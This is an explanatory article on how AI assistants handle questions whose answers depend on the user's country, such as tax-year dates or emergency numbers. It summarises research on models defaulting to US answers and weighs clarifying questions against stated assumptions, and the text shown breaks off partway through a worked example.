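# Inferring a user's country and context from language, and when to ask instead

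## What does a question leave unsaid about who is asking?

The same few AI assistants serve people in almost every country, but the answers to many everyday questions depend on the country, such as when the tax year ends, which number to call in an emergency, or how old a person must be to drink alcohol. People often don't mention the country when they ask. The assistant then has to infer it from other signs, ask for it, or answer without it.

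The answer to "When does the tax year end?", asked in English, depends on whether the person asking is in London, Sydney or Chicago. In London, it ends on 5 April. The UK government's page *Deadlines* gives the last tax year as 6 April 2025 to 5 April 2026. In Sydney, it ends on 30 June, since an Australian tax return covers 1 July to 30 June, according to myGov's *Tax time*. In Chicago, it most likely ends on 31 December. Most individual returns in the United States cover the calendar year, according to *Accounting Periods* from the IRS, the federal tax agency, although the IRS allows some filers a fiscal year ending on the last day of another month.

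Each of the three answers is correct for one person and wrong for the other two. Acting on the wrong one can cost money. A freelancer in London who thinks the tax year ended on 31 December will wrongly leave a February 2026 payment out of their 2025–26 return and may pay the tax on it a year late.

*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) uses this same question to introduce "locale-ambiguous" questions, whose correct answer differs by country and whose wording doesn't identify the country the speaker means. A locale here is a country or region and the language people use there, insofar as these determine facts such as laws, units and dates.

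### Why people leave the country out

The philosopher Paul Grice held that people in a cooperative conversation give as much information as the exchange requires and no more (*Paul Grice*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A Londoner who asks a colleague about the tax year therefore has no reason to add "in the United Kingdom", because both know where they are.

People are used to leaving their country and other context out of questions, and they do the same with assistants, which do not share their surroundings. Few notice that they have left anything out, because the short question has always worked at home.

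### A clear question with a fact missing

Strictly speaking, the "locale-ambiguous" tax question is underspecified rather than ambiguous, because its words are clear but a fact is missing. An ambiguous expression has more than one meaning, as "bat" does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) contrasts this with a speaker who has sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto and talks of going to visit "one of my sisters". That sentence has one clear meaning but leaves out where the speaker is going. The same entry separates ambiguity from context sensitivity: "I am hungry" is about a different person depending on who says it, while the word "I" keeps its meaning. "The tax year" arguably behaves like "I", because it refers to a different twelve months depending on where the speaker pays tax. Even on that view, the question is underspecified because it doesn't say where that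 is.

In *QuestBench*, a test of whether models can pick the right question to ask, Li, Kim and Wang (2025) make the distinction between ambiguity and underspecification precise by splitting the work into two stages. A system first turns the request into a problem, with variables, constraints that connect them and a target to solve for, and then solves it. Ambiguity arises in the first stage, when the words could yield several different problems, and underspecification arises in the second, when there is one problem but it lacks a value. In their example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question is how many she has now. The problem is clearly y = x₀ − x₁, with x₁ = 1, but it has no answer without x₀, the number of eggs she started with. They define a problem as underspecified if and only if the constraints and the known values together leave the target unknown.

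The tax question has the same structure. Let c be the country and y the date on which the tax year ends. The constraints form a lookup table: if c is the United Kingdom, y is 5 April; if c is Australia, y is 30 June; if c is the United States, y is 31 December. The question doesn't give c, so y is unknown, but a single reply naming the country settles it. The United States is slightly harder because of its exception for fiscal years, which makes the date also depend on the accounting period the filer has chosen. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, extend the scheme to problems that need several facts together, and point out that a particular case may need fewer facts than the worst case. Here, the Londoner only has to name the country, while the person in Chicago might also have to give the accounting period.

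The definition also implies that a missing country is sometimes harmless. If the answer is the same in every country where the user might live, the target is already known and the assistant doesn't need to ask. For example, Mor-Lan and colleagues note that the legal drinking age is 21 in both Indonesia and the United States.

Most questions about laws, dates and public services are only missing a country, but a missing country can occasionally make the meaning ambiguous too. "When does the football season start?" is about one sport in London and another in Chicago. "When is the tax deadline?" is ambiguous even once the country is known. For a UK taxpayer, it could mean 5 October (registering for a return), 31 October (filing on paper) or 31 January (filing online and paying).

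Huang and colleagues argue that ambiguity is usually easy to notice because the competing readings are there in the request. Nothing in the wording points to a missing fact, so an assistant can more easily overlook it. Users seldom realise which details the model still needs, and the model can guess them and sound just as confident as if the user had supplied them. In a longer conversation, the guess affects every later turn. An assistant that took the tax question to be American may go on to explain American forms and allowances to someone in Sydney, and the mistake may be noticed only at the end, if at all.

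### What an assistant has to go on

A message usually gives an assistant some clues about where the user is. The language is one, and regional spelling can narrow it further. Someone who writes "colour" is unlikely to be in Chicago, but could be in London or Sydney. In some languages the script also helps. Readers of Chinese mostly use traditional characters in Taiwan and Hong Kong, and simplified ones on the mainland. Currencies and units are useful too. Someone who mentions dollars probably does not pay tax in London, and if they also write "colour", they may well be in Sydney, Toronto or Auckland.

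Other clues come from outside the message. Earlier messages in the conversation may mention a city, an employer or a tax office. A user profile, if the service keeps one, may include a country setting or facts from past conversations. The service can also see the IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection and can be used to estimate roughly where it is. Whether the model receives that estimate depends on the product.

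None of these clues directly gives the user's jurisdiction, the country or region whose laws and public bodies apply to their case. A Londoner on holiday in Sydney connects from Australia, but their tax year still ends on 5 April.

Every written question is in some language, and in a first message that is often the only clue to who is asking. It is a weak clue, partly because countries share languages. Mor-Lan and colleagues count 29 countries where French is an official language, from France and Switzerland to Haiti and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. For their test, which covers 12 languages, they looked for countries with at least a million native speakers of each. Only four of the languages ended up with a single country, while Spanish had 20.

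People also live outside the countries that others associate with their first language. The United States is among the 20 places in the Spanish part of that test, so a question in Spanish may well come from Chicago and concern American law. Someone in Berlin may write to an assistant in English out of habit or because the work is in English, so a question in English doesn't always come from an English-speaking country. Even for the four languages with one country each, the language alone doesn't indicate where a native speaker who has emigrated now lives.

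### Five kinds of reply

When the clues do not settle the country, an assistant can still respond to the tax question in several ways.

| Reply | What the assistant might write |
|---|---|
| Silent assumption | The tax year ends on 31 December. |
| Stated assumption | In the United States, the tax year ends on 31 December for most people. |
| Multi-country answer | It ends on 5 April in the UK, on 30 June in Australia and, for most people, on 31 December in the US. |
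| General answer | Each country sets its own tax year. Your national tax authority publishes the dates. |
| Clarifying question | Which country do you pay tax in? |

The first two replies give the same date and are equally good for the person in Chicago, but they differ a great deal for the person in Sydney. Readers can see and correct a wrong assumption if the reply states it, but a silent assumption looks like fact. Replies also tend to silently assume the United States more often than the question or its language warrants, which is known as the US default.

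The other replies avoid guessing a single country, but each has a drawback. A multi-country answer is convenient with three countries but unwieldy with the 20 that share Spanish in the test above. A general answer is true everywhere but leaves out the date the person wanted. A clarifying question can lead to exactly the right date, but it adds another turn and needs careful wording, because "Where are you?" would mislead the assistant about the Londoner on holiday. The best reply depends on how likely a wrong guess is, how much harm it would do and how much trouble the extra question causes.

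Researchers grade these replies differently. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests whether models hold back from questions they cannot properly answer. A model passes on an underspecified request if it asks for clarification or gives a rounded answer with several perspectives, and fails if it gives a single answer with no disclaimer and no challenge to the question. Under that rule, a clarifying question clearly passes and a silent assumption clearly fails, but a stated assumption is harder to classify because it gives a single answer with a disclaimer of sorts.

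### How researchers came to the problem

Many questions that look clear have more than one plausible answer, although tests of question answering long assumed that each had only one. For *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) paid workers to search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each of 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google search. Over half of the questions in the development and test sets had more than one answer. The question of when the first Harry Potter film came out, for example, could refer to its London premiere (4 November 2001) or its general release (16 November).

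The researchers then sorted a sample of 100 questions by the source of the trouble. Unclear references to events were the most common, at 39%, and dependence on time accounted for 13%. Country was not one of the categories.

Standard question sets leave out many questions whose answers depend on place, probably because annotators often reject them when they cannot agree on which place to assume. Zhang and Choi (2021) therefore made their own for *SituatedQA*, a dataset of questions whose answers depend on when or where someone asks them, by deleting the place name from questions that had one. For example, the answer to "When was the last time states were created?" is 1959 in the United States and 1996 in Nigeria. Annotators still disagreed about some questions, such as "when were electric trains introduced", which can be read as asking about a particular country or the world. Models of the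 time were 10 percentage points less accurate when they had to answer for a rarely mentioned place than for a common one.

More recent estimates of how often questions leave something out are also high, but they cover much more than missing countries. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, used a language model to classify questions from four widely used test sets. It marked between 16% and 53% of them as underspecified, depending on the set. They count "what's the capital?" as underspecified because it names no country, but they also count a question about "the Giants", who could be a football or baseball team. Their classifier matched the existing labels only 71% to 77% of the time, so the percentages are rough even for this broad category.

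Researchers also disagreed early on about what a system should do once it has found several answers. Min and colleagues wanted it to list every answer, each with a reworded question that it answers. They avoided clarifying questions because these prolong the user's search. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) takes the opposite approach, pairing each of 5,653 ambiguous questions with a clarifying question that a language model drafted and people revised where necessary.

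Mor-Lan and colleagues focused on countries in their 2026 study, which neither of those projects did. They wrote 44 questions about matters such as law, dates and measurements, had them translated into 12 languages, and collected the correct answers for 49 locales. They then gave each question to 32 models with no instructions and no hint of location except the language, and recorded which locale's answer each model gave.

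## Which country do models assume when the question names none?

When a question in a language other than English names no country, models' replies include the United States answer about twice as often as coincidence would explain. Among countries that share a language, those with more speakers tend to come up more often. Both findings come from the test by Mor-Lan and colleagues, the most direct measurement so far of which countries models assume. Its score for the US default needs careful reading because a reply that lists the American answer beside several others counts as much as one that gives the American answer alone.

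### Building the test

The researchers began with about a dozen example questions and asked 16 bilingual annotators to suggest more, translate them and look up the answer for each country. Another annotator checked every translation and answer. The final 44 questions include "What is the national emergency phone number?" and "Is it illegal to carry pepper spray?" Each question has an answer for each of 49 locales, for a total of 2,156 answers. The locales cover only 46 countries because the United States appears under both English and Spanish, Canada under English and French, and Switzerland under French and German. If a question has no answer in a country, "not applicable" counts as the answer.

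The translations had to avoid implying a country. For example, annotators had to use the general Hebrew word for "parliament", because "Knesset" would have implied Israel. People in Israel would probably write "Knesset", so real questions may contain more clues about the country than these do.

The researchers asked each of the 32 models every question once in each language, producing 528 replies per model. One of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also judged the replies. It identified which answers from the key were presented as correct in each reply, ignoring any that appeared only for contrast, as in "unlike in the US". Human annotators agreed with 92% of a random sample of 80 judgments. When the researchers rescored the replies with GPT-5-mini as the judge, the models' scores for the US default barely changed (a correlation of 0.99).

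### Measuring the US default

Counting US answers is not enough, because some are also right elsewhere, like the drinking age of 21 in Indonesia. The researchers therefore subtract the share of US answers that coincidence would produce. For each language, they calculate:

US default = observed share − expected share

observed share = questions whose reply includes the US answer ÷ all questions

expected share = country answers that match the US answer ÷ all country answers

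The expected share is how often a model would give the US answer if it picked one of the language's countries at random and answered only for that country.

Suppose that only two countries use a certain language, one large and one small, and that a model answers four questions in it.

| Question | Large country | Small country | United States | Model's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency number | 112 | 911 | 911 | 112 |
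| Drinking age | 18 | 16 | 21 | 18 or 21, depending on the country |
| Number of public holidays | 10 | 12 | 11 | 11 |
| First workday of the week | Monday | Monday | Monday | Monday |

Three of the four replies include the US answer, so the observed share is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. The two countries have eight answers between them, and three match the US answer (911 in the small country and Monday in both), so the expected share is 3 ÷ 8 = 0.375. The US default is 0.75 − 0.375 = 0.375.

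In the real test, Mor-Lan and colleagues averaged the score over the 11 languages other than English, giving each language equal weight. The US answer appeared in 50% of replies, compared with the 26% expected from coincidence alone, so the average US default was 0.24. Almost every model scored above zero. Scores ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3, from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, to 0.42 for xAI's Grok 4. Because the expected share is the same for every model, Grok 4 must have included the US answer in about 68% of its replies. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from late 2025.

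The US default was largest in the category "State and Country", which includes questions about the currency, the national anthem and the type of electric plug. The US answer appeared in 41% of those replies, against an expected 10%. The gap was smallest, at 5 percentage points, in "Law", but that category lists only three questions (on jaywalking, paid holiday and pepper spray). Questions about the drinking age, the driving age and parental leave come under "State and Country", so the low figure for "Law" is weak evidence about legal questions in general.

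A model can default to the US in some requests and still name another country when asked for one. *Geography According to ChatGPT* (Janowicz, Mai and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 answered Japan 168 of the 200 times it was given the request "Name a country, please". Rewording the request as "Please name a country" made Canada the most common answer. Other requests did show an American lean. In an earlier study that the paper describes, all 11 models consistently chose San Diego Zoo when asked to name a zoo.

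The switch from Japan to Canada also shows how much a small change in wording can matter. Mor-Lan and colleagues used one wording and one reply per question in each language, so one reply changes a model's observed share in that language by 2.3 percentage points. The averages over 11 languages and 32 models are much steadier than a single model's score in a single language.

### Adding the US answer or replacing the local one

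How much harm a US answer can do depends on the rest of the reply, so the researchers sorted the replies into types.

| Type | What the reply does | Example from the test | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Gives a correct local answer and adds the US one | Asked in Korean for "my" phone code, a model said that it depends on location and listed the codes for Korea, the US and Canada, and Japan | 17.5% |
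| Selection | Prefers an answer that fits the US as well as one of the language's countries | Asked in Spanish for the emergency number, a model said 911, which is right in Mexico and wrong in Spain | 8.7% |
| Erasure | Gives the US answer in place of the local one | Asked in French when the constitution was signed, a model gave the date of the US Constitution | 6.5% |
| Framing | Explains the local answer by comparison with the US | Asked in Spanish how many forms verbs have, a model compared Spanish with English | 1.4% |

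Most of the remaining US answers were coincidences, which the researchers call valid overlap.

Erasure is the most harmful for someone who wanted the local answer, because the reply leaves it out. The reply in the French example was still a stated assumption rather than a silent one, because it named "the United States Constitution" instead of giving only a date.

Selection is harder to interpret. A model that gives 911 as the emergency number in Spanish may have assumed the United States or Mexico, which has more Spanish speakers than any other country. Both countries use 911, so the reply is the same either way, and it is correct for a Spanish speaker in Chicago.

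Intrusion is the largest group, but many of these replies may not be mistakes. The person who asked in Korean for "my" phone code had given no location, and Korean speakers live in many countries. A multi-country answer that explains this and lists several codes may well be the best reply available without asking for a location, but it still raises the model's US default.

### Why lists raise the score

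In the invented example, a model that gave only the US answer to all four questions would have an observed share of 1 and a US default of 0.625. A model that listed the correct answer for all three countries every time would get the same scores, because the US answer would still be in every reply. The first model would mislead most people in the other two countries, while the second would give everyone the right answer.

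A list that leaves out the United States can still score above zero. A model that named only the large and the small country would still have included 911 and Monday, for a US default of 0.5 − 0.375 = 0.125. In Spanish, a complete list must include the US answer, because the test counts the United States as a Spanish-speaking locale.

This happens because the observed share counts any reply that includes the US answer, however many others it lists, while the expected share assumes that the model answers for only one country. A reply that lists more answers is more likely to include the US one.

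Replies without a definite answer, by contrast, lower the US-default score. In 18.2% of replies, the judge found no answer from the key because the model refused, went off topic or named no concrete value. This rate ranged from 5% to 51% across models, and those that gave fewer definite answers tended to have a lower US default. A model can therefore score well by asking which country the user means, but also by failing to answer. When Mor-Lan and colleagues counted only replies with a definite answer, the models stayed in roughly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.81).

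As a rough estimate, if none of the intrusion replies counted as US answers, the observed share would fall from 50% to 32.5%, 6.5 points above the expected 26%. But the 26% assumes that every reply gives an answer. If about 18% give none, the expected share drops to about 21% and the gap grows to about 11 points. Some of the intrusion replies surely did mention the United States for no good reason, so the true gap is probably larger. Models therefore probably do lean towards the United States even when they give a single answer, but by less than 0.24.

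It is also unclear whether models add the United States to their lists more readily than other foreign countries. The judge's key contained only the answers for the language's own countries and the United States, so any other country in a reply did not count towards the score. The Korean reply, for example, also gave Japan's code. Scoring replies for Britain or Japan in the same way would show whether models favor the United States over other foreign countries.

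### Countries that share a language

The US default says nothing about which country a model favours when several share a language, so the researchers use a separate score, regional bias. They calculate it for each country:

regional bias = observed share ÷ expected share

The observed share is the country's share of all matches between replies and country answers in that language. The expected share is what it would get if the model picked countries at random. A score of 1 is neutral, a higher score means the country comes up too often, and a lower score means it comes up too rarely.

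In the invented example, the model's replies include the large country's answer three times (112, 18 and Monday) and the small country's answer once (Monday). Their observed shares are 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 and 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25. The researchers calculate expected shares by counting an answer once for every country that has it, because a random pick would hit a shared answer more often. Each country therefore gets one point for each of the first three questions and two for Monday. That is 5 points out of 10, so both expected shares are 0.5. The large country's regional bias is 0.75 ÷ 0.5 = 1.5, and the small country's is 0.25 ÷ 0.5 = 0.5. The researchers score a whole model by averaging how far each country's regional bias is from 1, which gives 0.5 here.

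In Spanish, the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina came up too often, while Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador came up too rarely. In French, France came up too often, and Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo too rarely. In English, the United States came up too often, and South Africa, New Zealand and Australia too rarely.

The English result matters because the US default score excludes English. Someone in Sydney who asks in English when the tax year ends is a typical example of a user misled by an American assumption, but their question doesn't affect the score of 0.24. Other work suggests that English replies do not all assume the same country. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) audited replies to legal and administrative questions in English and Chinese, and found that replies to the English questions were less tied to any single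 country.

Population accounts for part of the pattern. The researchers compared each country's regional bias, averaged over the models, with the number of people there who speak the language, including second-language speakers. A logarithmic curve fitted best, explaining 41% of the variation, against 14% for a straight line. On that curve, a country with ten times as many speakers has a regional bias 0.19 higher, for example 1.09 instead of 0.90. The paper calls models "demographic probability engines", which overstates the case because speaker numbers leave more than half of the variation unexplained. Spain, for example, has a high regional bias although Mexico has more than twice its population.

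Favouring large countries is sometimes reasonable. Suppose nine in ten speakers of a language live in the large country and one in ten in the small one, and they use an assistant equally often. If the assistant must answer for a single country, always choosing the large one makes it right for 90% of users, while choosing at random makes it right for 50%. Random choice is the ideal under the regional bias metric, so the metric measures whether countries get equal attention rather than how many users get the right answer. Always choosing the large country harms only people in the small one, who get the wrong answer whenever the two countries' answers differ.

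Regional bias was most extreme for questions on leisure and culture, where countries were on average 0.69 from neutral. The US default was only 0.07 there. This category lists only three questions, on winning the football World Cup, the average number of children and the retirement age, so one unusual question could strongly affect the result.

### What instruction tuning changes

A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers turn it into an assistant through instruction tuning, which trains it further to follow requests. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of about a dozen open models to see whether this tuning affects which countries the models assume. The models had 4 to 72 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

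Base models often carry on writing instead of answering, so the researchers put three short examples before each question for both versions. The examples asked for 2 + 2, the largest ocean and the planet closest to the Sun. These questions have the same answers in every country, so they showed the models the format without hinting at a particular one.

In every model family, the instruction-tuned version defaulted to the US more than the base version did. Regional bias mostly fell, as tuned models spread their answers more evenly across the countries that share a language.

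The researchers traced both changes to the number of answers in each reply. Base models tended to give one answer, while tuned models listed more. The increase in answers correlated very strongly with the rise in the US default (0.95) but much less with the fall in regional bias (0.47). Chance could easily explain the weaker correlation in such a small group of models (p = 0.146).

Mor-Lan and colleagues describe the higher US default as a "Cultural Alignment Tax", a loss of local fit that comes with making a model more helpful. They argue that tuned models offer several answers to be inclusive, but keep adding the United States as the extra one. That may be true, but longer lists would raise the US default under this scoring even if the models didn't especially favor the United States. The correlation of 0.95 is therefore weak evidence that tuning makes models more American in outlook, and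 better evidence that tuned models hedge more, which may help a user whose country is unknown.

### When the user names the country

If models give US answers only because they lack a location, naming the country should fix this. The researchers tested this by adding the country to each question, as in "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" The judge then checked whether the reply gave the right answer for that country and whether it mentioned the US answer.

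More accurate models gave US answers in a larger share of their remaining errors. A model's accuracy correlated with the US share of its errors at 0.49 across all models and 0.64 among those that got more than 70% right. The researchers conclude that the tendency to give US answers persists as models improve, while random mistakes disappear.

American errors can make up a larger share of a model's mistakes even as their number falls. Suppose a weak model makes 100 errors, 20 of them American, and a strong one makes 20 errors, 8 of them American. The American share has doubled from 20% to 40%, but the strong model's users see fewer than half as many wrong US answers. Naming the country is still worthwhile, especially with a strong model. The result is mainly useful to developers as a sign that the last errors to disappear may be American.

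Models also tend to default to American spelling and vocabulary. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) had models answer general questions in about 50 words, once in "English" and once in "British English". Most replies to the plain "English" request were in American English. Asking for "British English" made the replies more British, but much of the American wording often remained.

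### Do better models assume the US more often?

Within the model families that Mor-Lan and colleagues compared, larger models defaulted to the United States more than smaller ones, both before and after instruction tuning. They suggest that models do this more as they become more capable. *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in three OpenAI models. The researchers asked each model in 11 languages to list ten items in categories such as public holidays, songs, books and mountains, then counted how many of the ten belonged to the culture of the language. ChatGPT averaged 7.3 in English and 1.4 in the other languages. When asked for holidays in Chinese, it included Thanksgiving, Halloween and St Patrick's Day. Outside English, the older text-davinci-003 averaged 3.1 and the newer GPT-4 averaged 1.2.

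Those scores count anything from an English-speaking culture, so they do not show how often models assume the United States in particular. A request for ten songs also has no single correct answer, unlike a request for an emergency number.

Evidence on values is more mixed. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) compared six models' answers with the values of people in the United States and in the countries where the test languages are spoken. All six leaned towards American values in English, five did in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese. Newer models leaned less than older ones in Danish, but the lean did not change significantly in Portuguese or English. Overall, it neither rose nor fell consistently as models became more capable. These results concern values rather than facts such as voltages and tax dates, but they are a reason not to assume that every kind of American lean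 grows with a model's ability.

### What changes when each language has one right answer

*Location Not Found* records which country a model chooses and allows that several may be valid. Other tests set one correct answer for each version of a question and measure how often models give it. One of these, *XLQA* (Roh, Ju and Lee, 2025), contains 3,000 English questions from existing test sets and their translations into Korean, Arabic, Hebrew, Japanese, Russian, Vietnamese and Chinese, for 24,000 items in all. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 translated the questions, translated them back into English to check the meaning, and searched the web for an answer that suited the region of each language. Where the answers differed between languages, three people checked them against the evidence.

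For example, the researchers asked how long the Twin Towers took to build. Their answer is 11 years in English, for the World Trade Center in New York, and 4 years in Korean, for the LG Twin Towers in Seoul. Unlike the tax question, this one is ambiguous, because the name can mean either pair of buildings.

Roh and colleagues found that 2,356 of the 3,000 questions got a different answer in at least one language. They report this as 73.9%, but it works out to 78.5%. Either figure probably overstates how often the right answer depends on the region. Their examples include who won *America's Got Talent* in 2015 and when the Los Angeles Lakers last reached the playoffs, and the correct answer to each is the same in every language. Some of the differences may come from mistakes or from web sources of different ages.

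The models did much worse on questions whose answers differed between languages. The researchers scored each reply from 0 to 100 by how much its wording overlapped with the correct answer. Google's Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters) scored 57 on questions with the same answer in every language and 29 on the others. Alibaba's Qwen3 (14 billion parameters) scored 54 and 25. GPT-4.1 scored 91 overall, but that figure can't be compared with the others because GPT-4.1 also wrote the answer key.

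Comparing two prompts comes closer to measuring what a model assumes. With a plain request for a short answer, Qwen3 scored 23 on average. When the prompt told it to answer for a region where people mainly speak the language of the question, the score rose to 33. In Japanese it rose from 19 to 44, while in Hebrew it stayed at 16. This suggests that the model could sometimes give the regional answer but did so only when told to. However, the longer prompt was almost identical to the one GPT-4.1 followed when writing the answer key, so some of the gain may come from answering in the expected form.

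*XLQA* also allows only one answer per language, so it can't show whether a model neglects some of the countries that share that language. In the Twin Towers example, the Arabic version stands for the United Arab Emirates, although people in many countries speak Arabic. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) criticise treating a language as a region. They collected more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions, largely from local exams and licence tests in 86 countries, and translated each into English. One category covers questions whose answers vary by region, such as those about speed limits and voting ages.

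Translation removes the clue the original language gave about the country, so comparing the two versions shows roughly how much that clue helps. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three models from 2026, which are newer than any in *Location Not Found*.

| Model | Answer varies by region, original language | Answer varies by region, English | Same answer everywhere, original language | Same answer everywhere, English |
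|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.7 | 69.7 | 81.1 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2 | 71.6 | 78.7 | 76.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.9 | 67.7 | 77.0 | 76.0 |

All three models did worse in English even on questions with the same answer everywhere, so translation itself lowers scores somewhat. On questions whose answers vary by region, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 lost about 2 points more, and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 7 points more. Most of the open models did better in English, but several gained less on questions whose answers vary by region. Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters, for example, gained 7.3 points on questions with the same answer everywhere and 3.6 on those that vary.

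## Whose rules does an answer about law or public services apply?

*Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, an audit of English and Chinese replies by Zhizhi Wang and Harini Suresh, found that chatbots mostly answer questions about law or public services asked in Chinese with information about China or a general answer. When the same questions are asked in English, they give American rules, a comparison of several countries or general principles. Assuming the wrong country can do more damage here than in a question about plug types, because every agency, condition and deadline in a long answer about tax returns or unemployment insurance may come from that country.

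### How the audit worked

Wang and Suresh listed 60 topics on which people deal with the state, such as income tax, overtime, patient rights and free expression. They removed the names of countries, statutes and agencies, and wrote each topic as a short noun phrase, for example "Tax filing and payment procedures". A bilingual researcher produced matching versions in English and Chinese.

Four of the seven models came from US developers (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese ones (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B). Each model answered every prompt in both languages under three system prompt conditions. A system prompt is a standing instruction that a developer places before the user's message. The first condition had no system prompt, the second told the model to be "a helpful assistant" and answer directly and concisely, and the third told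 it to give only one answer. There were 2,520 replies in total (60 prompts × 2 languages × 7 models × 3 conditions).

One annotator read all the replies without knowing which model had written them, and labelled each with the country whose rules it mainly described. A reply could count as American without naming the United States, for instance by referring to the IRS. There were separate labels for replies that covered several countries without settling on one and for general replies that fitted no particular country. A second annotator also labelled 150 of the replies and chose the same label for 83%.

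### Replies with no system prompt

The table shows the percentage of replies of each kind when the researchers added no system prompt.

| Developer | Language | US rules | China's rules | Another country's rules | Several countries | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | English | 29.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 35.0 | 34.6 |
| US | Chinese | 0.8 | 42.9 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 48.8 |
| China | English | 16.1 | 7.8 | 1.7 | 61.1 | 13.3 |
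| China | Chinese | 1.1 | 61.7 | 0.6 | 18.9 | 17.8 |

The language of the prompt affected which country's rules a model described more than the developer's home country did. Models from US companies described American rules in only 2 of their 240 replies in Chinese. In English, models from Chinese companies described American rules about twice as often as Chinese ones.

Under all three conditions, all seven models described China's rules more often in Chinese than in English, and American rules more often in English than in Chinese. The strength of this pattern varied widely between models. Over the three conditions together, GPT-5.4 described American rules in 25% of its English replies and Gemini 3 Flash in 54%. With so few models, the average effect is also uncertain. For the US-developed models with no system prompt, the share of replies about China was 42.5 percentage points higher in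 Chinese than in English, with a 95% interval of 17 to 65 points.

The near absence of American rules in Chinese answers does not necessarily contradict the US default that Mor-Lan and colleagues measured. Their score includes lists, which Wang and Suresh put under "several countries", and the two studies also differ in topics and languages. The audit therefore fits the view that, at least in Chinese, much of the US default consists of American answers added to local ones.

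When the system prompt included a request for a direct and concise answer, the China-developed models compared several countries in 27% of their English replies, down from 61%, and gave general answers in 52%, up from 13%. The US-developed models changed much less.

### What happens when the model must give one answer

When the system prompt required a single answer, 74.5% of all English replies described American rules and 53.3% of all Chinese replies described China's. Comparisons of several countries almost disappeared.

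The instruction names no country, so it can't explain why models choose the United States in English and China in Chinese. It mainly stops them from listing several countries. Their choice of country has to come from the prompt and from what they learned in training. Models showed the same preference without the instruction, in the replies where they settled on one country. In those replies, the US-developed models chose the United States 96% of the time in English and China 98% of the time in Chinese.

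However, the forced replies are a poor guide to how strong the preference is. Wang and Suresh ran the models at a temperature of 0.1, which can make a mild preference look like a near certainty. This setting raises the probability of each possible next word to the tenth power, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the choice of country comes down to one word, and a model gives the United States a probability of 0.6 and the United Kingdom 0.4. It will then choose the United States about 98% of the time, because 0.6¹⁰ ÷ (0.6¹⁰ + 0.4¹⁰) ≈ 0.98.

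Forcing also had very different effects in the two languages. Across all seven models, the share of English replies with American rules tripled, from about 24% with no system prompt to 74.5%, while the share of Chinese replies with China's rules barely changed, from 51% to 53.3%. In the China-developed models, the latter share fell from 61.7% to 46.1%, while general answers rose from 17.8% to 47.2%. A general answer, such as a definition of unemployment insurance, is also a single answer and doesn't require choosing a country.

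The 74.5% figure is therefore most relevant to products whose developers tell the assistant to give one short answer. For assistants without that instruction, 24% is the better estimate, at least for prompts like these.

### Noun phrases, real questions and Chinese characters

People rarely write to an assistant in noun phrases. "Unemployment insurance and its coverage" reads like an encyclopedia title, so a general overview is a natural reply. Someone who asks "How long will I get unemployment benefit?" wants a number, which an overview can't give. Real questions may therefore draw more single-country answers than the audit found, although they may also contain more clues to the right country.

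Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used *WildSEEK*, a collection of 3,077 English queries that people had put to chatbots, to test whether replies fell back on American laws, institutions or norms when the query gave no explicit sign of a country. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in 9.1% of replies on average.

The 9.1% rate is well below the 24% in the audit, but many of the 3,077 queries left little room for this kind of error. "Foods high in protein" needs much the same answer everywhere, and another query, about value-added tax in the Philippines, names its country. Only 247 of the queries are about law. The rate is probably higher for legal questions that don't name a country.

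Web search did not solve the problem. With search on, the average rate was higher, at 13.1%, and only the Gemini model improved significantly. Ceron and colleagues tested only for improvement, so the increase may be due to chance.

The audit's Chinese prompts have a different weakness because they use simplified characters, which already point to mainland China. Some of their vocabulary does too, such as the mainland legal term for "administrative reconsideration" in the prompt on administrative appeals. The English prompts also contain a few clues, such as the American spelling "labor". Some of the difference between the languages may therefore come from script and word choice. Repeating the test with traditional characters and Taiwanese terms would show how much.

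Most people who write in simplified characters live in mainland China, but assuming that a user does is less sensible if the assistant is not officially offered there. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not officially offer their assistants in mainland China, so people who use them in Chinese are more likely than other Chinese speakers to live elsewhere.

The labels also don't show how often models ask for the user's location or state which country an answer covers, as Wang and Suresh recommend. Replies that asked which country the user meant had no label of their own, and a reply that begins "In the United States" is labelled American, just like one that starts explaining IRS forms without naming the country. Wang and Suresh studied only the replies, so we don't know from their audit how many readers would notice the wrong country or act on its rules.

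### A Chinese speaker who works in Germany

Unemployment insurance is one of the 60 topics, and Wang and Suresh mention that a wrong assumption could mislead a user in Germany. Suppose this user grew up in Chengdu, works in Berlin and has just heard that their company plans to cut jobs. They ask an assistant about unemployment insurance, writing in Chinese because they find official matters easiest to follow in that language. German rules apply because the job is in Germany, and the Federal Employment Agency is the office responsible.

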